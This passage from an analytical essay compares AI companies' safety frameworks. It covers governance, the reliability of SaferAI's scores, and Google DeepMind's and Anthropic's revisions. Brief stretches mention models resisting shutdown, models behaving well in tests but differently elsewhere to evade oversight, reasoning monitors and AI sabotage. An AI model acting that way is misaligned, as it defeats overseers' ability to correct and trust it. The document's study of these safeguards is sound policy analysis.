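| Who decides? | An unnamed governance function | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
| Who can object? | Escalation procedures exist, without details | Internal teams comment on reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously |
| Who can block? | The governance function, by finding the risk unacceptable | The chief executive and the officer; no stated veto for anyone else |
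| Whom does the company tell outside? | It "aims" to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | It will notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2, and publish summaries of its reports |

Anthropic's answers are more specific, and it also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches. But the chief executive is one of the two people who decide, and the policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, receive the decision before the company acts on it. This is a much weaker check than the one held by OpenAI's board, which can reverse managers' decisions.

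In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust more power to object. The Trust can now request an external review of the company's Risk Reports and approve or reject its choice of reviewers, although requesting a review doesn't by itself delay a release.

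## How repeatable and valid the scores are

An analyst who scores versions of a framework with a rubric needs to know how far to trust the scores. A score is repeatable if another scorer, or the same scorer a few months later, would give the same number. It is valid if a higher number means less risk. If analysts scored frameworks by counting pages, they would all get the same result but learn little about risk. A score that varies from scorer to scorer can't track risk well either.

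SaferAI has published several rounds of ratings, which makes them a good test case. Its rubric has 65 criteria, and SaferAI marks each one in fixed steps, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

### How SaferAI settles on a score

One SaferAI researcher scored the first three dimensions for all twelve companies, and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed the scores and the reasons for them, and the team revised them until "there was minimal substantial disagreement", according to Stelling and colleagues. They report no measure of agreement.

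This process catches mistakes and helps the team treat companies alike. It doesn't show how closely independent scorers would agree, because the reviewers started from someone else's scores and reasons. The same person gave the first scores for three of the four dimensions, so that person's idea of what deserves 50% affects most of every company's total.

The share of criteria on which two scorers agree can overstate how repeatable the scores are, because SaferAI gives so many scores of 0% or 10% that scorers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this. Suppose two people sort the criteria into "10% or less" and "more than 10%", and each puts 70% of them in the lower group. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means they achieved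 only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. For SaferAI's full scale, a weighted kappa would treat scores of 50% and 75% as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0% and 75%.

### Scores that moved without a revision

The next best evidence comes from texts that SaferAI scored more than once. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI's July 2025 ratings already used 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute imports SaferAI's ratings into its own index, and its *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025) include detailed July scores. SaferAI published new scores later that year in the first version of its paper, then titled *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and again in the third version in 2026.

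Google DeepMind and xAI revised the frameworks that SaferAI was scoring during this period. OpenAI and Anthropic did not, so they can serve as a control group.

| Company | New text between the scores? | Identification, July 2025 to first version | Governance, July 2025 to third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | 27% to 32% | 38% to 35% |
| Anthropic | No | 28% to 26% | 48% to 49% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17% to 22% | 16% to 11% |
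| xAI | Yes, draft to final | 5% to 22% | 23% to 16% |

Google DeepMind's identification score rose five points after it revised its framework, but OpenAI's rose by the same amount with no change to its text. Google DeepMind's governance score fell five points, only slightly more than OpenAI's three-point drop. Two unchanged frameworks are too few to establish a margin of error, but they show that rescoring alone can produce changes of this size. Rescoring is less likely to explain xAI's 17-point gain.

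The scores for individual criteria changed much more than the table shows. SaferAI raised OpenAI's score for covering known risks from 50% to 75%, and its score for justifying the risks it leaves out from 10% to 50%. Those two changes would have added 13 points to OpenAI's identification score, but that score rose by only five. SaferAI must therefore have cut OpenAI's score for risk modelling, which concerns how a model could lead to harm, from roughly 36% to the 18% it published later.

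Within Anthropic's governance score, SaferAI also raised the mark for naming who is responsible for each risk from 25% to 50% and lowered the mark for escalating incidents from 75% to 50%. The two criteria had equal weight in July, and with those weights the changes cancel out.

Stelling and colleagues say they keep their methodology fixed so that readers can track companies over time. Either the fixed criteria allow very different judgements, or the detailed checklists behind them changed. Either way, a reader comparing the published scores would see progress or decline that did not come from the companies.

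The scores also differ between versions of the paper. On risk analysis, SaferAI raised OpenAI from 25% to 28% and Google DeepMind from 18% to 21%, lowered Meta from 30% to 27%, and left the other nine companies unchanged. These changes helped cut Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the total score from two points to one. Microsoft's governance score went from 42% to 24% and its treatment score from 12% to 28%, either because SaferAI reassessed the company or because it corrected a mistake. Since each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, the two changes together would lower Microsoft's total by only half a point.

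The third version contains contradictions too. Stelling and colleagues write that Meta leads on risk analysis with 30%, but the table that follows shows OpenAI leading with 28% and Meta at 27%. They also score G42's internal audit at 25% in one passage and 10% in another. These look like editing slips, but they matter more because the companies' scores are close.

But some companies' scores are very close. Anthropic's total is 34.25% and OpenAI's is 33.25%, calculated from the rounded dimension scores. If OpenAI had scored 39% on governance instead of the 35% in SaferAI's table, the two would tie.

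A single judgement can have a similar effect. The criterion for covering known risks makes up half of one subdivision, which makes up 40% of risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion is therefore worth 5% of the total, and raising its score one step, from 50% to 75%, adds 1.25 points, which is more than the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores.

If a revision changes the total by one or two points, an analyst should therefore treat the old and new versions as tied until a specific passage explains the difference. Stelling and colleagues lowered some marks after reading version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Those marks are better evidence than the total, because readers can check them against the sentences that changed.

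### Why raters disagree

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch ranks it far below. Investors face a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that produce such ratings and divided the causes of their disagreement into three:

- scope, or which subjects each agency counts
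- measurement, or how it scores the same subject
- weights, or how much each subject adds to the total

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. These shares may differ for AI companies, but separating the three sources of disagreement is still useful.

Scope explains much of the gap between SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's scores. For AI Lab Watch's planning category, Stein-Perlman (2025) asks whether a company is preparing for dangerous capabilities to appear soon and for safety to be hard. He gives Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0%. SaferAI assesses only frameworks, so it gives no credit for plans that a company publishes elsewhere.

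Yet raters also disagree when they grade frameworks alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gives Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for their safety frameworks and Meta a D+. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind that year. Differences in measurement or weighting are the likelier cause here.

The institute uses SaferAI's ratings as part of its evidence for this domain, so its grade is not a fully independent second opinion. Its expert panel seems to have read that evidence differently. Stelling and colleagues object that such panels rely heavily on undocumented judgement calls, which makes it hard to tell where the two assessments differ.

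Scores can differ widely depending on the scoring method, even when everyone agrees on which sentence is relevant. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's "may be updated" 75%, but the phrase would earn nothing in a count of firm commitments.

Raters also differ in how high they score everyone. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' policies with 42 practices recommended by the UK government, and no company met more than 82% of them. SaferAI's highest total is 35%. The two groups assessed different documents against different criteria, so the gap doesn't mean that AI companies became less careful. An analyst should therefore never compare one rater's score for an old version with another rater's score for the new one.

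The rough ranking of companies is more stable than their total scores. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two overall. That supports a claim that Anthropic's framework is better than Cohere's, which SaferAI scored at 8%, but it doesn't help distinguish two versions of a framework whose scores differ by a point.

### Whether a higher score means less risk

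Even a perfectly repeatable score could mislead, because SaferAI gives a company credit for having a commitment that may be too weak to prevent harm. SaferAI also judges the text without checking what the company does.

xAI's disclosure score illustrates the problem. In the 2026 paper, xAI is one of three companies with 75% for committing to publish risk assessments on an ongoing basis. But the month before it published the text that SaferAI scored, xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. This did not breach the later text, but it shows why a reader trying to predict xAI's next disclosure should look at its record as well as its score.

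Security scores also depend on how much a company discloses. Amazon got 74% for its measures to protect model weights, the highest mark of any company, after describing its security in nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. xAI got 0% for writing that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon's security may well be better, but a company with excellent defences would also have scored close to zero if it had published so little about them.

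Stelling and colleagues argue that the text of a company's framework is linked to what the company does. They note that some companies with small safety teams score higher than companies with larger ones, and suggest that a team without the influence to shape public commitments may also lack influence over decisions about risk. This is plausible but untested. Lawyers at a large company might just as easily remove a promise that its safety staff still keep.

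The December 2025 grades allow a rough check, because the Future of Life Institute graded frameworks separately from other parts of companies' safety work.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B | C− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C |
| xAI | D+ | D | F |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D+ |
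| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D+ |

The three companies with the best framework grades also have the three best grades for risk assessment. Among the other five, a better framework grade doesn't go with a better risk assessment grade. Z.ai has a lower framework grade than xAI and Meta but a better one for risk assessment, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have the same risk assessment grade as xAI and Meta despite getting an F for frameworks. xAI has the worst grade for current harms, though frameworks mostly address more severe risks.

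This is weak evidence that good frameworks go with good practice, and weaker evidence that the frameworks cause the good practice. A company that takes safety seriously may do both. The panel's general opinion of a company may also have influenced its scores in every column. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found this effect among the agencies they studied, which tended to give a company higher scores on individual subjects if they viewed it well overall.

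More text is not a reliable sign of progress either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published and updated fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

A stronger test of validity would check whether companies with higher scores behave better. Researchers could measure the same conduct at every company, such as how many days after releasing a model it published the test results. Counting how often each company breaks its own framework would be a worse measure, because it would favour vague frameworks, which are harder to break.

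GovAI's rubric is an attempt to include conduct from the start. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask how likely a company is to comply, how difficult its commitments are to meet, and whether the staff who carry them out have enough power. These questions are more closely related to risk than whether a framework contains a particular sentence, but they are harder to answer from a document. Alaga and colleagues warn that criteria like theirs may produce inconsistent scores, so making a rubric more valid can also make it less repeatable.

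### SaferAI's help with G42's framework

SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework before scoring it. G42 came third of the twelve companies in the first version of the paper, with 25%. Stelling and colleagues publish a reason for each score, so readers can look for favouritism.

G42 got 90% for external audit after promising yearly audits "to verify compliance with the Framework" and advice from outside experts. Anthropic got 75% for roughly yearly outside reviews, and Stelling and colleagues criticised Anthropic for limiting those reviews to whether it follows its procedures. G42's audits seem to have much the same limit, but they didn't criticise G42 for this. The expert advice may justify G42's higher mark, but the reasoning given for the marks doesn't make that clear.

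For internal audit, by contrast, Stelling and colleagues scored Microsoft higher than G42. They gave Microsoft 50%, although they were unsure whether its auditors would examine more than procedural compliance. In the same passage they gave G42 only 10% because its auditors would check compliance and not whether the safeguards work. Together with the previous case, this looks more like uneven scoring than a consistent preference for G42.

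People who helped write a framework will tend to include what they believe a good framework needs, and then reward those features when they score it. They could apply every criterion fairly and still favor the framework, because the criteria reflect their own views. Published reasons are less helpful against this subtler bias. To check for it, someone who had no part in the framework would have to score it with a rubric that SaferAI did not design.

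The same concern applies to companies SaferAI never advised. Stelling and colleagues recommend specific changes that would raise each company's score, and acknowledge that ratings could encourage safetywashing, in which a company improves its image without becoming safer. If a revision adopts the wording of a published checklist, the analyst should ask for evidence of new practice before treating the higher score as an improvement.

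### A better test

Blind scoring would remove one source of bias. Scorers who know which version is newer may expect progress, or expect the company to be backing away from its promises, and read ambiguous sentences accordingly. The organisers should remove names, dates and version numbers from both texts, and vary which one each scorer reads first.

Blinding has limits because anyone who follows the field will recognise "Tracked Capability Levels" as part of Google DeepMind's version 3.1. The organisers could replace such terms with neutral ones and recruit risk managers from industries such as aviation, who are less likely to know the documents. After scoring, the organisers should ask each scorer to guess which text was newer. If about half guess correctly, the blinding probably worked.

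Each scorer should first grade the framework alone. Alaga and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, in which participants give grades, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then update the grades. The discussion can correct misreadings, but it also moves people's grades towards those of the most confident speaker. The organisers should therefore publish kappa for the grades given before the workshop and report the later grades separately.

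The texts should include at least one framework twice, under different labels. Any difference between its two scores must come from the scoring, so readers can compare it with the difference between the old and new versions' scores. With four scorers, SaferAI's 65 criteria and two versions, each company would require 520 judgements, plus 260 for each duplicate. To reduce this workload, the organisers might restrict the test to criteria on which the text has changed.

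They should also recompute the totals with several sets of weights. The next table shows these totals for four companies, based on SaferAI's 2026 scores for analysis, treatment and governance and its 2025 scores for identification.

| Company | Equal weights | Treatment 40%, others 20% each | Governance 10%, others 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 | 35.60 | 31.30 |
| OpenAI | 33.25 | 34.20 | 32.90 |
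| Meta | 21.25 | 21.00 | 22.50 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.25 | 21.60 | 22.10 |

Anthropic and OpenAI stay well ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta in every column. But Google DeepMind overtakes Meta if treatment is given more weight, and OpenAI overtakes Anthropic if governance is given less. So the weights can change the order when scores are close, even though they explained little of the overall disagreement among the six agencies.

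These steps would make scores more repeatable, but they would add little evidence about what companies do. For that, Alaga and colleagues propose audits in which a third party gets confidential information and access to key staff. An auditor could find out whether Google DeepMind reopens its safety cases after an incident. Adding more blind scorers would not help with this, because they read only the framework, which says that the company "may" do so.

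## Adding up a revision that gains scope and loses specificity

Most readers can't audit Google DeepMind, so they have to judge its framework from the published texts. Some of the changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 strengthen the framework and others weaken it. The ledger below lists the main changes, one per line.

| Result | Dimension | Change from 2.0 to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Scope | Harmful manipulation has a critical capability level (CCL), though an exploratory one |
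| Gain | Scope | Large-scale internal use needs a safety case once a model reaches an AI research CCL |
| Gain | Scope | The safety case rule covers all external deployments, not only general availability |
| Gain | Commitments | Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment |
| Gain | Commitments | Google reviews the framework at least once a year |
| Gain | Safeguards | Google uses its security recommendations when it decides whether a risk is acceptable |
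| Gain, probably | Thresholds | Automating the work of "any team" of AI researchers is enough to reach the automation CCL |
| Loss | Commitments | Updating safety cases after release is optional |
| Loss | Scope | The separate section on misalignment is only illustrative |
| Loss | Thresholds | No CCL for cheap, automated cyber attacks |
| Loss | Thresholds | A model reaches the AI research acceleration CCL only after Google has used it to speed up research |
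| Loss | Safeguards | No list of evidence for reviewing safeguards after release |
| Loss | Safeguards | No control evaluations for the monitor that reads a model's reasoning |
| Loss | Safeguards | Rivals' weak safeguards can help to justify a release |
| Loss | Oversight | No named councils, and no approval of response plans |
| Not comparable | Thresholds | Weapons: help with "protocols" became uplift in unpublished scenarios |
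| Not comparable | Thresholds | Sophisticated cyber attacks: a tenfold cut in cost became "sufficient uplift" |
| Not comparable | Thresholds | AI research: the baseline of 2020–2024 became "historical rates" |

The last three definitions all became less specific, and Stelling and colleagues count the rewritten definitions as losses. But a vague threshold may be higher or lower than the exact one it replaced, so outsiders can't tell whether these three also became less strict.

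As with firm commitments, a count of the lines proves little.

### The dominance test

An analyst can sometimes judge a revision without weighing its changes against each other. Under the dominance test, a revision is plainly stronger only if it is stronger on at least one dimension and weaker on none.

Neither version is plainly stronger than the other, because version 3.0 adds a threshold for manipulation but weakens oversight. Anyone who calls one version stronger overall has to decide how much each change matters.

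Even if Google DeepMind reversed every loss, an analyst still couldn't say that the new version is no weaker, because some lines can't be compared. For example, the analyst can't tell whether the weapons threshold rose or fell.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the dimensions. If every line counts as its own dimension, almost any long revision will fail the test. Broader dimensions make it easier to pass, but they hide trade-offs. For example, saying that scope rose in version 3.0 is already a judgement, because the analyst has to decide that its coverage of manipulation and internal use outweighs its weaker section on misalignment.

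### The break-even weight

When a revision fails the dominance test in both directions, its total score depends on the weights. Suppose that scope rises by *a* points, specificity falls by *b* points and nothing else changes. If scope has a weight of *w* and specificity has the remaining 1 − *w*, the total changes by:

*wa* − (1 − *w*)*b*

This is positive only if *w* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*), which is the break-even weight.

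Suppose, for illustration, that a revision raises a framework's scope score by 20 points and lowers its specificity score by 10. The total rises only if scope gets more than 10 / (20 + 10), or one third, of the weight. With equal weights the total rises by 5 points, but if scope gets only a quarter of the weight, it falls by 2.5. Two analysts who agree on every score could therefore disagree about whether the revision made the framework stronger, because they weight scope and specificity differently.

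They could also disagree about the sizes of *a* and *b*. SaferAI's checklist has four main risks: cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. A framework that expands from three of these risks to all four gains 25 points on a 100-point scale. If the list had ten risks, adding one would gain 10 points. If specificity falls by 10 points either way, the break-even weight is 29% with the short list and 50% with the long one.

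Any total score also assumes that a gain in one area can offset a loss in another. A hospital worried about ransomware gets little from a threshold for manipulation, but it may lose something when Google DeepMind deletes the threshold for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. An analyst writing for organisations like this should score each risk separately.

### How SaferAI scored the added risk

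One criterion in SaferAI's rubric, worth 5% of the total, directly rewards adding manipulation because it measures whether a framework covers the main risks in the literature. Google DeepMind scored 75% on it, tied with OpenAI for the highest score, and Stelling and colleagues note that no other company covers all four risks on their list.

A neighbouring criterion, also worth 5%, covers whether the company justifies the risks it leaves out. Under the checklist, a company can also meet it by covering all four risks and breaking loss of control down into narrower ones. Stelling and colleagues say Google DeepMind does both, but they gave it 10%. They may have found the breakdown insufficiently detailed, though a company that covers the whole list has few omissions to justify. A mark of 75% would have added 3.25 points to Google DeepMind's total and put it ahead of Meta.

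Several other criteria require a company to define something, such as a threshold or a risk tolerance, "for all risks". A company that adds a risk but describes it vaguely could therefore lose marks it would have kept by leaving the risk out.

Google DeepMind gained five points on risk identification, exactly what raising its mark for known risks by one step, from 50% to 75%, would add. But OpenAI also gained five points without a revision, so the new threshold may not be the cause. Stelling and colleagues list five losses and no gains in their table of changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0.

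That table doesn't give the size of each reduction, but SaferAI's weights allow a rough estimate. The next table assumes every affected mark moved one step on SaferAI's scale. In each row, the first mark is assumed and the second is published.

| Criterion | Share of total | Assumed change | Effect on total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 5.0% | 50% to 75% | +1.25 |
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | 2.0% | 90% to 75% | −0.30 |
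| Defining capability thresholds | 2.2% | 50% to 25% | −0.55 |
| Defining a risk tolerance | 2.3% | 25% to 10% | −0.35 |
| Having a committee that advises management on risk | 0.8% | 25% to 10% | −0.13 |
| **Total** | | | **about −0.1** |

On these assumptions the two versions tie, because the gap between their totals is smaller than the change that rescoring an unchanged text can produce. The break-even formula gives the same answer. Scope rises by 25 points and the other four marks fall by a weighted average of 18, so the versions would break even if the criterion for known risks, which covers scope, had about 42% of the combined weight of the five. It has 40%. If SaferAI cut any of the other four marks by more than one step, version 3.0 would fall further behind.

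### Whether the rubric favours specificity

SaferAI's rubric favours specificity because its scoring scale measures detail. On each criterion, a company gets 25% for "limited information", 50% for "decent information" and 75% for "substantial detail". Specificity therefore affects the marks on all 65 criteria, while adding a risk directly raises those on only one or two.

Stelling and colleagues justify marking discretionary wording down by arguing that one function of a framework is to specify practices before a risk materialises, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them in time. This is a good argument, particularly because naming a new risk barely constrains a company, whereas a precise threshold limits what it can release. Stelling and colleagues also accept that external audits can provide accountability without firm public promises, and some of their criteria reward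 this. Google DeepMind gained little from those criteria, scoring 10% for external audits.

But precise rules about weapons don't address a risk that the framework leaves out. A company's first description of a new risk will usually be vague, and a rubric that penalises all vagueness could discourage companies from including a risk until they know how to measure it. SaferAI's scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can hold Google DeepMind to account than of whether its staff are watching for more dangers.

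### Conflicting accounts of version 3.0

Google DeepMind presented version 3.0 as a stronger framework. Flynn and colleagues announced the manipulation threshold, the safety cases for internal use, the "sharpened" definitions and a fuller description of risk assessment. They said the company had drawn on lessons from using earlier versions, but did not say which lesson led to which change.

News reports from the same day gave a similar account. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) said the new version would strengthen oversight. It described the additions, quoted only the company and mentioned none of the losses. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) presented resistance to shutdown as one of the new threats the framework addressed. This threat was not entirely new, because Google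 DeepMind had already included deceptive alignment in version 2.0.

These accounts conflict with SaferAI's less than they seem to. Flynn and colleagues describe what the company added, while Stelling and colleagues describe what it removed or loosened, and both are mostly accurate. They directly contradict each other only about the capability thresholds, which are described as "sharpened" in one account and less precise in the other. Both descriptions could be right, since only the company's staff can see the scenarios behind the new definitions.

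SaferAI's paper also contradicts itself. Its summary of Google DeepMind's strengths still includes the involvement of three named councils, but the table of changes shows that version 3.0 no longer names them. Anyone who read only the summary would think the framework still named the councils.

Version 3.0 is a weaker basis for holding Google DeepMind to account than version 2.0. The manipulation threshold is a gain, but it covers one risk and the company calls it exploratory. The losses in oversight and monitoring affect how the company handles several risks, including the most severe ones. Someone who mainly wants to know which dangers the company looks for could reasonably prefer version 3.0.

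### Version 3.1

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, calls version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement". The reviewer likes the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), the higher security level and the clearer five-step description of risk management, and tentatively welcomes the absence of a separate compliance framework, which means readers don't have to work out which document counts. The verdict is the reviewer's own, not GovAI's official position.

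The favourable verdict is right when version 3.1 is compared with version 3.0. Version 3.1 does fail the dominance test, because Google loosened its rule for reassessing improved models and removed one of the misalignment levels, but these losses are small. If the gains were worth 20 points and the losses 2, again for illustration, the total would rise as long as the gains had more than 9% of the weight. Failing the dominance test doesn't mean that two versions are about equally strong.

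However, an improvement on version 3.0 doesn't necessarily undo what version 3.0 lost. The next table follows up the main losses.

| Loss in version 3.0 | State in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Misalignment section only illustrative | Largely repaired by the TCL for stealth and situational awareness |
| No list of evidence for reviewing safeguards | Partly repaired: Google mentions incidents, but not continued testing |
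| Rivals' weak safeguards can help to justify a release | Still there, and also applies to the weapons TCL |
| No named councils or approval of response plans | Still missing |
| No CCL for cheap, automated cyber attacks | Still missing |
| AI research acceleration CCL depends on past use | Unchanged |
| Vague definitions of the misuse CCLs | Unchanged |

The repair for misalignment has a gap. Google can accept the deployment risk of a model that reaches the stealth TCL if it judges either that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. But a model that can evade basic oversight might behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, so evidence about its propensities would be hard to trust.

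In version 3.1, Google also extended the comparison with rivals to deploying models at the new weapons TCL. The passage on monitoring is still loose. Google writes that what it learns will "allow us to enhance" its tools and policies, but this wording doesn't oblige it to reopen a safety case.

The GovAI reviewer criticises Google for saying only that it may involve outside experts "as needed", without explaining when or what information they would receive, and for not explaining in the governance section who can block a release. The review mentions neither the comparison with rivals nor the fact that version 2.0 was more specific about oversight. These omissions are understandable in a review of what changed since version 3.0, but they mean that its praise isn't a verdict on the changes since version 2.0.

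Version 3.1 is therefore stronger than version 3.0 in accountability and in the range of dangers it covers. The comparison with version 2.0 is still mixed. Version 3.1 covers more risks, has a useful lower tier and recommends better security against misuse, but it gives outsiders less information about who oversees the company's decisions and lets rivals' conduct influence those decisions more.

Publicity was a poor guide to which revision was better. Google DeepMind gave version 3.0 a full announcement, but introduced version 3.1 with a short note added to the same page.

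### Reporting a mixed revision

An analyst who has to report on a mixed revision should start with a verdict for each dimension. For the move from version 2.0 to 3.0, it might look like this:

| Dimension | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Mixed | Yearly reviews gained, duty to update safety cases lost |
| Thresholds | Less specific, strictness mostly unclear | Vaguer definitions, with a clear loss for simple cyber attacks |
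| Scope | Stronger | Manipulation and internal use outweigh the weaker misalignment section |
| Safeguards | Weaker | Rivals' weak safeguards can now help to justify a release, control evaluations removed |
| Oversight | Weaker | Councils and approval of response plans removed |

The analyst should then show which weights would change the overall verdict. With five dimensions there is no single break-even weight, but the analyst can vary the weight on scope, keep the other four in the same proportion to each other, and report where the total changes sign. If no reasonable weight changes the sign, the analyst can call the revision stronger or weaker without qualification.

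The verdict should also name its purpose, because the purpose is what justifies the weights. A regulator deciding what it can enforce has good reason to put most of the weight on commitments and specificity. A researcher studying which risks companies have begun to take seriously would put more on scope. With the illustrative scores used earlier, a short verdict could read:

Version 3.0 is a weaker basis for holding Google DeepMind to account than version 2.0. But it covers more risks, and readers who give scope more than a third of the weight would call it stronger.

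The report also has to name the older version used for comparison, since small changes can add up over several revisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has dropped its fixed schedule for evaluations since version 1.0. By version 2.0, the company intended only to evaluate its models "regularly", so an analyst who compared later versions only with 2.0 would miss this change.

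## Judging a revision that swaps promises for disclosure

Google DeepMind mostly loosened or tightened its existing rules, so an analyst can compare each old rule with its replacement. But Anthropic has twice changed the kind of commitment it makes. In October 2024 it stopped prescribing certain tests and instead required itself to argue that its models were far enough from danger. In February 2026 it replaced its general promise to hold back dangerous models with a promise to publish more about them.

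### The numbers removed in version 2.0

After Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, SaferAI cut the company's grade from 2.2 to 1.9, on the scale it used at the time, because the new version replaced precise rules with qualitative ones. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still lists those changes, and the next table shows the main ones.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Result |
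|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | 1% of compute | Match the effort expected of attackers | Less specific |
| Safety margin | Sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how further scaling would change results | Less specific |
| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Less specific |
| A model that can copy itself and survive unaided | Stronger safeguards | More tests, and faster preparation of safeguards | Looser |
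| AI research | No threshold | New threshold | Wider scope |
| Reporting | No Capability or Safeguards Reports | Both reports required | Easier to check |

Outsiders lost the stated buffer, which was the margin between the models Anthropic was testing and ones that would be dangerous, measured by how far the company could scale up its training. Suppose a model trained with 10 units of effective compute passes its tests, and the true buffer is sixfold. A dangerous model would need at least 60 units, so Anthropic can test again at 40 units, when compute has quadrupled, before anything dangerous exists. Version 2.0 called for new tests after a fourfold increase, but without a stated buffer, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is soon enough.

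In its defence, Anthropic says that specific methods go out of date as research advances, and that nobody yet knows how to predict the right buffer with confidence. Its review of the policy's first year supports the second point. Anthropic disclosed there that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning. The old rule therefore gave less protection than a reader would expect from the number. But Anthropic could report this shortfall, like the evaluations that finished three days late, only because the rule was precise.

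Some of the new wording could be stricter. If well-funded attackers would spend 5% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, Anthropic would have to do more work to match them than the old 1% required. The affirmative case also puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. The idea comes from safety cases, and the company said in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced version 2.0, that it had drawn on risk management in other high-consequence industries.

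SaferAI's lower grade fairly reflects how far outsiders could hold Anthropic to the text of its framework, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic tested its models less carefully. Anthropic could have satisfied both sides by keeping the sixfold buffer as a target and reporting, after each round of tests, how uncertain it was about meeting that target.

### What version 3.0 removed, added and kept

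Version 3.0 changed far more. The next table relies mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post that gives their own views.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back models | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready, with an exception for rivals' conduct | No general promise to pause |
| Security against state attackers | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
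| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for automating an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | New category |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering overall risk and some internal models |
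| Future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific goals |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedure | The same, plus expert review of some Risk Reports |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No pledge to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In place | Kept, whatever rivals do |

Risk Reports do well on the six questions used earlier to test commitments. Anthropic says it "will" publish them at a set interval and lists what they must contain. It has to explain why it went ahead with a model and, if its case rests partly on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, compare its safeguards with theirs. But Williams and Freund note that the contents overlap with what companies are expected to report under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code. An analyst should give Anthropic the most credit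 for what it tells the public beyond that.

The Roadmap is much less binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says only that the company will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious because it can't reach them. The Roadmap's early results are hard to interpret. By 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met two goals: to launch ambitious security research projects, and to write an internal report on how data retention affects its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, though Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

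Expert review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has reached the AI research threshold. Anthropic says it is already running trial reviews, so it may do more than the text requires.

The timing of the lower AI research threshold's removal raises a question, as the timing of the insider footnote did in May 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and the attached duty to make an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

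Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to reach the threshold, and Risk Reports now cover similar ground. This makes it less likely that the company was trying to avoid scrutiny. But Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and still comply with the policy, whereas an affirmative case with that conclusion would have failed.

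### The case for dropping the promise

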